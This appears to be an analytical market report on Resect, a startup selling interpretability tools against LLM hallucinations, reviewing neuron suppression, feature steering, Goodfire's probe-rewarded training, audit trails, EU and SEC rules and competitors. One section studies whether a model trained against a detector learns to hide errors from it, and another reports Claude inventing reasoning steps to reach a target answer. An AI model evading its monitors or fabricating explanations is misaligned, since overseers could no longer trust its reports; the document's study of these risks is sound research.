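Software can also suppress particular neurons in the model. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that produces one number, which the layer multiplies by a set of weights and adds to its output. Suppression multiplies that number by a factor *β* below 1, and a factor of 0 switches the neuron off.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons connected with hallucination in six models. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. A classifier with a penalty for using many neurons then selected those that best predicted wrong answers. The selected neurons made up less than 0.1% of each model's total.

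Turning these neurons up made the models more compliant. They were more likely to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers, to abandon a correct answer when a user doubted it, and to follow harmful instructions. Turning the neurons down generally had the opposite effect. This could prevent some hallucinations, since a model that rejects the premise about cats won't invent an answer based on it. But Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not the accuracy of ordinary factual answers, and they concluded that simply suppressing the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

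In a replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) switched off nine hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%. They present the difference as confirmation that the neurons affect behavior, which is fair, but a customer would want accuracy to rise.

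Their method may partly explain the result. They counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that had become more cautious would score lower. They also seem to have switched off every neuron the classifier used, while Gao and colleagues altered only those that were more active in wrong answers. Finally, 19 of the 22 neurons they found across three datasets closely tracked other neurons, which could still serve the same function.

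The neurons also differ by subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on them in six fields, including law, finance and science. The detectors' average AUC was 0.78 in the field they were trained on but only 0.56 in other fields. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that suppression may need a separate set of neurons for each field, which would mean extra work for Resect in every industry it sells to.

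The most encouraging results come from work on fake citations. For each part of a reference, Chen and colleagues found a separate set of 30 to 224 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predicted errors. They then switched off one set at a time and had the model write new references.

| Part of the reference | Normally correct | Correct with that part's neurons off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | +6.5 |
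| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | +6.2 |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 54.6% | 55.2% | +0.6 |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | −2.0 |
| Venue (journal or conference) | 41.2% | 35.1% | −6.1 |

Each condition had only about 100 references, so the gain on titles comes from six or seven of them. Suppression wasn't very precise either, since switching off the author neurons lowered title accuracy to 69.1%. The best result for years came, unexpectedly, from quadrupling the strength of the DOI neurons. Quadrupling the title neurons cut title accuracy to 4.7%, so it is much easier to damage recall this way than to improve it.

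Still, the gains on titles and authors show that removing an influence can sometimes produce a true answer. The model may have stored the right title along with a wrong one that it normally gives. It could also choose which papers to cite, so it may have switched to better-known ones, which it couldn't do when asked about one particular composer.

A feature is a pattern spread over many neurons. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The software can then set an unwanted feature to zero and put the resulting activations back into the model.

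In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, had Gemma 2B-IT summarize 1,006 articles. They used a separate model to score each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). A statistical model then predicted the scores from the features that were active while Gemma read the article, and explained about 27% of the variation. Setting the ten most important of 16,384 features to zero lowered the average score of the 252 most hallucinated summaries from 0.91 to 0.72.

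The fall is substantial, but a summary that scores 0.72 is still bad. Choosing the worst quarter may also exaggerate the effect, because extreme cases tend to score better on a second attempt if the writing is at all random. Anyone judging the method for a product would also need to know how it affects summaries that were already accurate.

Mila's *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them* makes much larger claims for the same work than the paper, which calls the method primitive. It describes a method to "detect and eliminate hallucinations" and to "surgically" identify and suppress their causes, and it ends with a section headed "Ready for deployment". Resect uses similar wording, which could describe a result about as large as the paper's or a much better one.

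### Goodfire's training experiment

The best published result, from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, combines several of these methods with retraining. Goodfire studies the internals of AI models and competes with Resect. The team used about 20,000 prompts that Obeso and colleagues had written to elicit long factual answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to label the claims in Gemma's answers.

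One probe found where each claim began and ended, and another estimated the probability that the claim was false. When that probability was at least 70%, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, trained on about 628,000 Gemma responses that Gemini had graded, estimated whether a retraction or correction had dealt with the error.

Prasad and colleagues used the score from these last two probes as the reward in reinforcement learning. Gemma received it only if a copy of the original Gemma judged its response readable and specific. Retractions are easier than corrections, so they reduced the reward for retractions by about a third and adjusted it further during training, aiming for three corrections for every two retractions. Training lasted 360 steps.

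In the final test, Gemma wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the software inserted the best one into the answer before Gemma continued. Hallucinations fell by 58% overall. The table shows the sources of this reduction, using averages calculated from the study's detailed results.

| What the count includes | False claims per answer | Reduction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | n/a |
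| Trained Gemma, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with retractions and corrections inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting errors resolved and adding correct claims spoiled | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, came from inserted text such as "actually, let me check that" leading Gemma to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next. Gemma also made fewer claims in total, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

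Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company halved a model's hallucinations through training informed by its research on model internals. That reduction is for the whole system; without the probes, the trained model hallucinates only 10% less. The original Gemma, with the probes and inserted text but no retraining, hallucinated 31% less. This is encouraging for Resect because it shows that an in-stream tool can substantially reduce hallucinations without changing the model's parameters.

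Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning Gemma on the graded examples, which Prasad and colleagues also tried and with which the full system achieved 39%. They spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The saving is slightly smaller if it includes having Gemini grade the examples for the reward probes, which would have cost about $22,000 at 3.5 cents each.

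Even this system corrected only about one in eight of the false claims in the trained model's answers. The probes caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%. Gemma may have retracted more claims than it corrected because it often lacked the correct fact.

### What the corrections cost

Training did little measurable harm to Gemma's other abilities. Its scores stayed within about a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU. The tests may not have detected all the damage, though, because the original Gemma scored much lower on some of them in the team's setup than Google reports, including 23 instead of 84 on a mathematics test.

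Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers and rated the trained model's answer better in about half of them (50.9%). But this comparison left out the inserted text. A user would see about six interruptions in each long answer and might find them irritating even when they were right.

About 3% of answers with inserted text became incoherent. In one, the user asked about a US Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. Gemma began with a good correction but later wrote, wrongly, that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect a better model and more training to solve this.

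False alarms are a bigger problem, because the trained model stood by almost none of the correct claims that the probe wrongly flagged, while the original Gemma stood by 38% of them. This is probably because training never rewarded standing by a claim. The system spoiled about 0.9 correct claims per answer, or just under 2% of the correct ones, and directly resolved 32% of the false ones.

That trade-off is good for Gemma, since more than a quarter of its original claims were false, but it would be bad for a much more accurate model. If only 20 claims in 1,000 were false, a system with the same rates would resolve six or seven of them and spoil about 18 correct ones. The two effects balance when about 5% of claims are false. This calculation leaves out the benefit to later text, and a developer could reduce the damage by raising the alarm threshold. Resect would still need to show that its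 tools help on the accurate models its customers are likely to choose.

### Whether the model learned to evade its detector

Training a model against a detector could also teach it to hide the signs of an error and go on making it, because the model earns a reward whenever the detector flags no error. The developer would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the training had worked.

To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues applied the probes during training to the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text. The model in training could change its words but not the activations that the probes used.

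The precautions seem to have worked. The detection probes caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, even though they ran on the trained model's activations for the latter. Responses selected with the reward probes were also equally good whichever model's activations the probes used. Gemini's web searches confirmed that false claims had become rarer. Without inserted text, the trained model made as many claims as before, so the drop wasn't simply due to vaguer answers.

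This is fairly strong evidence, but it covers only one model and 360 steps of training. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evasion might appear with more training. The model could also have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, because Gemini both labeled the training data and graded the final results. The team did check many of the labels by hand.

A poor reward can do harm even without evasion. In an earlier version of the experiment, the team rewarded Gemma according to the model's own written judgments instead of the probes, and Gemma hallucinated more. Resect also used reinforcement learning on its models but hasn't said what supplied the reward. If the reward came from Resect's own detector, a customer should ask for results from a test that doesn't rely on that detector.

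## Explaining an error and keeping an audit trail

A bank that catches and corrects a false statement may still have to explain the error to a customer or a regulator. Resect says its software can interpret and audit a model's behavior as well as change it. A bank could use such a tool to claim that a sentence was false, that the model wrote it for a particular reason, or that a stored record proves both, and each claim needs different evidence. A probe provides evidence only for the first, and that evidence is probabilistic. A score of 0.88 for "1891" means that the activations resemble those the model produced for false statements in the probe's training data. The score doesn't show why the model wrote that year, and someone still has to check a biography of the composer to confirm that the year is wrong.

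The easiest way to get an explanation for an error is to ask the model, but models can make up explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, the model worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate value in its written reasoning so that the steps would lead to that answer. An auditor who saved those steps as the explanation would be recording a false account of how the model reached its answer.

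### How researchers look for a cause

Listing the neurons that were active doesn't explain much, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to wrong answers, for example, also affected whether a model followed harmful instructions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore work with features, such as those for Texas or for unfamiliar names. Instead of a sparse autoencoder, they trained a related network, called a cross-layer transcoder, that reproduces the output of Claude's neurons from a dictionary of 30 million features. In simplified form:

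neuron output = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Here *a* is how active a feature is, *d* is the list of numbers that the feature contributes, and *e* is the part of the output that the features do not reproduce. Almost every *a* is zero for any one token, so a person can examine the few active features. Researchers name a feature by reading passages that activate it.

The researchers next trace a single prompt by calculating how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's choice of token. They discard the weak links and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the main path ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The model also used a shortcut that skipped Texas.

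The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer Sacramento. This is a form of steering, but it is used here to test the explanation, so a change that has the predicted effect supports the explanation even when the new answer is worse.

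### Why a model answers when it lacks the fact

The case closest to Resect's business concerns an unknown person called Michael Batkin. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it completed the sentence with "pickleball". When a user asked the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

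The attribution graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that make an apology more likely. Features that respond to any conversation with the assistant activate this group, so Claude declines by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names also make declining more likely. When the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "basketball".

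Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the "can't answer" group receives +4 by default and is active whenever its total is above zero. Michael Jordan's name contributes −6, which brings the total to −2, so the model answers. Michael Batkin's name contributes nothing, so the total stays at +4 and the model declines. A moderately famous person's name might contribute −5, which brings the total to −1, so the model answers even if it has never learned the fact the user wants.

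Something like this seems to have happened when a user asked Claude for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. Claude also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the study's authors. Activating the known-answer features then made it invent a paper for him.

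In the composer example, the equivalent explanation would be that the model recognized her name but had never learned when she died. That would be more useful to a publisher than a score of 0.88, because it would suggest that the model could make the same error about other people whose names it only recognizes, and that the software should look up their dates instead of relying on the model's memory. The explanation wouldn't supply the correct date, since suppressing the features in the Karpathy case made the model refuse to answer rather than name a paper he had written.

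In the Karpathy error, the model's answer drew on a real link between the name and the subject, so it also resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to detect with probes. Known-entity features might help catch such errors if they are reliably weaker when the model lacks the fact. But the evidence that they are weaker comes from very few questions, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't test the features as a detector.

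Ferrando and colleagues (2024) provide separate evidence for the mechanism in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Using sparse autoencoders, they had already found directions for known and unknown entities in one of Google's Gemma models. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused to answer. They also found that the directions disrupt later attention steps, which normally carry facts about an entity to the last token, where the model predicts its next word.

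Ferrando and colleagues used existing autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the directions they found also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had. Two teams found similar features in different models with different tools, so the known-entity mechanism is unlikely to be a quirk of Claude or of Anthropic's method.

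### How much these explanations cover

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model was doing. The share could be lower for a random sample of flagged sentences from long business documents.

The work is also slow. The team reports that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and usually understands the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. If a publisher's system flagged 100 sentences a day, analyzing them all this way would take 100 to 200 hours of expert time and might explain 25 of them. AI agents could probably do much of this now, but someone would have to check that they had named the features correctly.

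A missing explanation is also hard to interpret. The team studied how Claude writes rhyming poems and found that it often picks the rhyming word before starting the line. But they found features for these planned words in only about half of the poems, and couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned the others or the tool had missed the plan. An empty "cause" field in an audit file would be ambiguous in the same way.

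Two of the medical cases show that a hospital could get uneven results. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache and high blood pressure, and Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. Suppressing them made Claude suggest asking about appetite instead, which fits the other diagnosis it had considered, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

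In the other case, a 45-year-old man has swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and Claude suggests asking about chest pain. That is a good question for distinguishing heart failure from a blocked artery, but the graph didn't show whether Claude was comparing the two conditions. Lindsey and colleagues warn against concluding from such cases that hospitals can trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

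### Objections to the explanations

One objection is that the graph explains a substitute for the model. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original perfectly, and nobody can interpret the remaining error. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, which is a serious gap for companies that use a model to answer questions from their own files. If the model made up a figure because it attended too little to the right line of a report, the graph wouldn't show why.

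The team replies that they tested their explanations on Claude itself. That answers much of the objection, but the tests had problems. In the Batkin and Jordan experiments, they had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. Under their explanation, activating the unfamiliar-name features should have made Claude decline the question about Jordan, but it wasn't enough. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Some of the tests also pass automatically, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at their altered values. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in Claude's final answer.

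Another objection is that researchers can make a method look better than it is by choosing their cases. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their sample is biased, and describe the cases as proof that particular mechanisms exist. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results. This is a good defense of the research, but it helps a product like Resect's less, because an auditor needs to know what caused the sentence the software flagged, even if it would make a poor case study.

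Researchers also disagree about what causes hallucinations. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a hallucination as a gradual drift in meaning from one layer to the next, which is different from a switch failing to stop the model from answering. Both could be right, since the switch would explain why the model answered at all and the drift might explain why it gave a particular wrong answer. But two auditors who favored different theories could record different causes for the same sentence.

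It is also unclear how well the known-entity result carries over to other languages. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Ferrando and colleagues tested only English. In the post's Arabic experiments, steering at three or more times the normal strength made the model produce German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. The model also placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic, and steering worked on that false answer too. This is weak evidence from a small model, but it supports the view that these features track whether the model has an answer, not whether the answer is true.

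Some researchers would give up on full explanations for now. In *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, ffabffrasca argues that explaining a complex failure such as hallucination from a model's internals still seems an open problem. The post favors finding internal patterns that accompany misbehavior and using them to detect and correct it. It links this approach to "pragmatic interpretability", the Google DeepMind interpretability team's term for preferring methods that demonstrably help people audit, predict and control models.

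Lindsey and colleagues agree that simpler methods such as probes are useful, but they argue that a probe can only test an idea somebody already has, and that finding the right idea is often the hard part. Nobody would train a probe for known-entity features without first suspecting that they exist. The pragmatic view is attractive for Resect because the company could drop the promise to interpret errors and still have a useful product if its detector worked.

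A customer may not need to know what inside the model caused an error. Many business tools work in several steps, for example by summarizing 20 reports separately and then merging the summaries. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* traces unsupported content back through the intermediate texts to the step where it probably entered. If that step is the summary of the seventh report, an editor can correct the summary and run the merge again. The trace doesn't explain why the model misread the report, but it should work even with a closed model, as long as the customer has kept the intermediate texts.

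### The polygraph comparison

SiliconANGLE reported that Resect describes NeuroWave as a polygraph. The comparison is fair in that both rely on indirect signs, but software can do more with activations than the comparison suggests. A developer can test a probe on thousands of statements that people have already checked. Two auditors who apply the same probe to the same activations will also calculate the same score, while two polygraph examiners can read one chart differently.

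Activations also help produce the model's answer, so researchers can change them and see whether the answer changes. Sweat may accompany a lie but doesn't cause it, so reducing someone's sweat wouldn't make them more honest.

An obscure subject or an unusual name can raise a probe's score even when the statement is true, just as fear can raise an innocent person's pulse during a polygraph test, and users can't tell the reason from the score alone. If NeuroWave only displays such scores, "polygraph" is a fair name for it. If it can trace a flagged sentence to a cause such as a misfiring known-entity feature, it is a much better tool than a polygraph, but Resect hasn't published an example.

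The polygraph comparison is also odd for a company selling to compliance departments, since many US courts do not admit polygraph results as evidence. Resect is not the first to use it. Cisco offers PolygraphLLM, an open-source toolkit for detecting hallucinations.

### What one audit record could contain

Resect hasn't published the format of the audit trail that GeekWire described. The table uses invented values to show what a useful record might contain if the software replaced "1891" in the composer example after a search.

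| Field | Entry | What it helps prove | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and software | Names, versions and a fingerprint of each file, including the probe | Which files an auditor needs to repeat the check | That the server really ran those files |
| Prompt | The question, any hidden instructions and all supplied documents | What information the model received | That the documents were accurate |
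| Time | December 4, 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | The order of events, if the clock was right | That anyone read the answer at that time |
| Text before | "She died in 1891." | What the model first wrote | That 1891 is wrong |
| Probe score | 0.88 at "1891" | That the probe reacted to this date | That the date is false, or why the model wrote it |
| Threshold | 0.70 | That the software followed its own rule | That the rule was a sensible one |
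| Intervention | Deleted the date, searched and rewrote the sentence | What the software changed | That the change was an improvement |
| Text after | "She died in 1888." | What the software sent to the reader | That 1888 is right |
| Tamper check | A code calculated from this record and the one before | That nobody has edited the record since an outsider received the code | That the entries were true to begin with |

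None of these fields shows that the correction was right. To show that, the record should also include the passage from the biography that gives 1888 and the name of anyone who checked it. If the software steered the model instead of searching, the intervention field would need the layer, direction and strength for anyone to be able to repeat the change.

The record doesn't have to include the activations if the model is open-weight. An auditor can recompute them by running the saved prompt and the original text through the same model, and then apply the same probe. Since the text is already fixed, the random choice of tokens doesn't matter.

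The recomputed score may differ slightly because different chips and software round numbers differently. With a threshold of 0.70, this wouldn't change the decision for a score of 0.88, but it could for a score of 0.701. A cautious company could save one layer's activations for each flagged token, which takes about 8 kilobytes per token on Qwen3-8B. With a closed model, the auditor can't recompute anything and has to trust the model's maker.

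The file fingerprints and the tamper check both use a hash, a short code that software calculates from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code. To link the records, the software includes the previous code in each new calculation:

*H*ₙ = hash(record *n*, *H*ₙ₋₁)

If someone later changes the score in record 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. But a company that controls the whole log could change the record and then recalculate its code and every later one. To guard against this, the company can send the latest code every hour to an outsider, such as a timestamping service or the customer's own auditor. The outsider can then detect changes to anything older than the last code it received.

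A hash chain can't show that the software recorded the right number. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem by letting one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A company could use one to prove that a particular probe gives 0.88 for a particular set of activations. Proving that those activations came from the stated model would take much more computation, because the proof would have to cover the model's calculations too.

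A log that covers only flagged sentences also leaves out every error the probe missed. Saving the probe's score for every token would fix this and take only about a kilobyte for a 500-token answer, at two bytes per score. If a reader later reports that a date is wrong, the company can look up the date's score. A score of 0.69, just under the threshold, would suggest that the threshold was too high, while 0.05 would suggest a kind of error that the probe can't detect.

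### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A chatbot that answers questions about a magazine's archive would normally be outside both groups.

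Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the changes took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments, available on EUR-Lex, postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. The EU's reasons included delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

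| Article | Duty | Start for Annex III uses | Start for Annex I products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | December 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
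| 72 | The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 |

Article 72 is in a part of the Act that the EU didn't postpone, so it formally applies already. But it probably has little effect before December 2027, because it requires providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) to check that their high-risk systems continue to meet requirements that aren't yet in force. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

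None of the four articles requires a record of activations. Article 12 refers only to "events", which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page shows must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits: the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems should record, and suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes made by users.

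A log with the prompt, the time and both versions of the text would therefore probably satisfy Article 12, and a bank could produce one without Resect. Probe scores could still be useful for identifying risky situations, but they would be optional. Evidence of the probe's accuracy belongs in the technical documentation rather than the log. According to the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that documentation should describe a system's capabilities and limitations and how the provider tested it.

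Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to requiring explanations. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". This applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it would be hard to read as a duty to trace features.

Article 14 could create a difficulty for software that corrects answers silently. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and they can hardly reverse a change they don't know about. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which an already "corrected" answer might well make worse. Showing the overseer the original sentence beside the new one would help with both problems.

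Article 19's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a bank, but the article has a special rule for finance. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, financial institutions that are providers must keep the logs as part of the documents they already hold under EU financial services law. Data protection law can also override the six-month minimum. Prompts often contain personal details, so a hospital might have to delete one that its auditor would like to keep.

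Other provisions in the amendments could also affect Resect's sales in Europe. Systems already on the market before the new start dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward. A bank with an older high-risk system would need legal advice on whether adding software that rewrites answers counts as such a change. For medical devices and other products, the Commission can limit the logging and oversight duties where existing safety law gives equal protection, and it must specify how by August 2, 2027.

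A company whose tool forms part of a high-risk system also has a duty to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt, so Resect's promised open-source tools could be exempt too. A commercial NeuroWave inside a bank's credit system probably wouldn't be, and a bank might prefer the commercial version for that reason.

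Regulators may still be able to demand more than the logging rules require. The amendments let the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order some companies to explain their systems and keep all the data it considers necessary. In an investigation, that data could conceivably include activations. The power mainly covers very large online platforms and companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. A hospital that runs Resect's tools on someone else's model would normally fall under national regulators instead.

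The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 is a useful comparison because it is strict about tampering. It requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep copies of the business messages they send for at least three years. Suppose a broker's chatbot drafts a message saying that a fund charges 0.5% a year, and the software changes this to 0.7% before sending it. The firm has to keep the 0.7% message. The rule probably doesn't cover the discarded draft, since nobody sent it, and it doesn't require the firm to keep activations or probe scores.

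Since amendments in 2022, broker-dealers that keep electronic records have been able to choose between storage that nobody can overwrite or erase and a complete audit trail. The audit trail must record who made each change or deletion and when, and it must allow the firm to recreate the original record. A hash chain alone wouldn't be enough, because it reveals that someone altered a record but can't restore the original.

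## Competitors, customers and the money in this market

Ordinary logs would satisfy most of these record-keeping rules, so Resect can't count on regulation alone to sell its tools. It also has to compete with Goodfire, which has far more money and a published result on hallucinations, and with free software that already does some of what Resect promises.

### How the $25 million compares

Resect's round is large for a company that hasn't announced a customer, but its best-known rivals have raised much more.

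| Company | Date | Amount | Investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed (lead), Menlo Ventures and others | Not announced |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | About $9 million | Initialized, Y Combinator and others | Not announced |
| Goodfire | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures (lead), Anthropic and others | Not announced |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital (lead), Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt and others | $1.25 billion |
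| Scaled Cognition | June 2026 | $100 million | Khosla Ventures (lead) | About $750 million |
| **Resect** | September 2026 | $25 million | Unnamed private equity investors | Not announced |

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds, about eight times Resect's total. SiliconANGLE covered the first round in *Goodfire AI raises $7M to demystify AI systems using mechanistic interpretability techniques* and the second in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Anthropic also invested in Goodfire. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that he considers research into models' internal mechanisms one of the best bets for making models understandable and steerable.

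OpenAI has also been interested in Goodfire and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff tried to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This is good evidence that a company that builds models will pay for tools that examine their internals, but weaker evidence that a publisher will pay for tools that catch factual errors such as a wrong date.

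Dina (2026) attributes the Scaled Cognition valuation to the Wall Street Journal in *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*. Guide Labs lists its backers on its website without amounts, and the $9 million figure comes from press reports.

Companies that monitor AI agents have raised much less than Resect. ChatSee raised $6.5 million to build a "failure memory" for enterprise AI agents (Dotson, 2026, *ChatSee raises $6.5M to build ‘failure memory’ for enterprise AI agents*). Asymptote Labs followed with $5.5 million in October, and Pretxt with $5 million in November. LangChain is the exception, with $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, but it already has a large business, with more than 7,000 organizations running, testing or governing agents on its LangSmith platform (TrustList, *LangChain raises $300m at a $3bn valuation to build out LangSmith*).

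Any figure for Resect's valuation is a guess. If the valuations in the table include the new money, investors got about 12% of Goodfire and 13% of Scaled Cognition in their latest rounds. If Resect's investors got a similar share for their $25 million, the company is worth around $200 million. But Resect has announced no customers and might have had to give up a quarter of its shares, which would make it worth $100 million.

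### Investors without names

Strictly, private equity means funds that buy large stakes in established companies, often with borrowed money, and later sell them. Startups as young as Resect normally raise money from venture capital firms. But people also use the term loosely for any investment in a private company, including by wealthy families, so the term is little help in identifying who invested.

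A well-known lead investor would give customers some reassurance, because such firms usually examine a company's technology and risk their reputation on it. Resect's unnamed investors may have done the same, but outsiders can't ask them what they found. Knowing who they are would also help customers spot conflicts of interest. For example, a bank using Goodfire's tools to compare Anthropic's models with a competitor's can take into account that Anthropic owns part of Goodfire. Owens told GeekWire that Resect was connecting with "Northwest capital markets leaders", which might suggest regional investors but doesn't identify any.

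A public filing may show whether Resect has received all $25 million or only a first installment. American companies that raise money privately usually file a short notice, Form D, with the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the amount sold, the number of investors and the names of executives and directors, but it generally doesn't name the investors.

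A staff of 50 would cost $12.5 million a year if each employee cost $250,000, including taxes and benefits. At that rate, the $25 million would last two years. Computing costs would shorten that time, and sales would extend it.

### What the rivals sell

Goodfire works on existing models, mainly for companies that train or fine-tune their own. Its main product is Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model and reports the results. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* says customers can use it to see what drives a model's predictions, diagnose failures and change the model's behavior. Its tools include probes and sparse autoencoders, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, so it has the basic components for a hallucination detector.

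Prima Mente, an early Goodfire customer, had a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA. Goodfire's researchers found that the model relied mainly on the fragments' length, which the existing scientific literature had not linked to the diagnosis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Making a discovery about a specialized scientific model is very different from catching a false sentence in a bank's chatbot, but Goodfire also competes directly with Resect because its platform offers monitors that run while a model is in use.

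Guide Labs builds models that people can interpret from the start, instead of trying to decipher existing ones. In June 2026 it introduced Clarity, which identifies the part of a prompt responsible for the output, as Guide Labs' *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* explains. If the prompt included the composer's biography, an editor could see whether the year came from the right line. Without the biography, Clarity would have no line to show, though that could be a useful warning.

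Scaled Cognition also builds its own model, and argues that developers have to build reliability into a model because they can't add it afterward. This contradicts the approach behind Resect's in-stream tools, which are added to someone else's model. Scaled Cognition overstates its case, since Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire cut Gemma's hallucinations by 31% using only probes and inserted text. Its promise that its model will not give a wrong answer is also hard to believe unless the model often declines to answer. But Dina reports that Fortune 500 companies in financial services, healthcare, telecom and insurance already use it.

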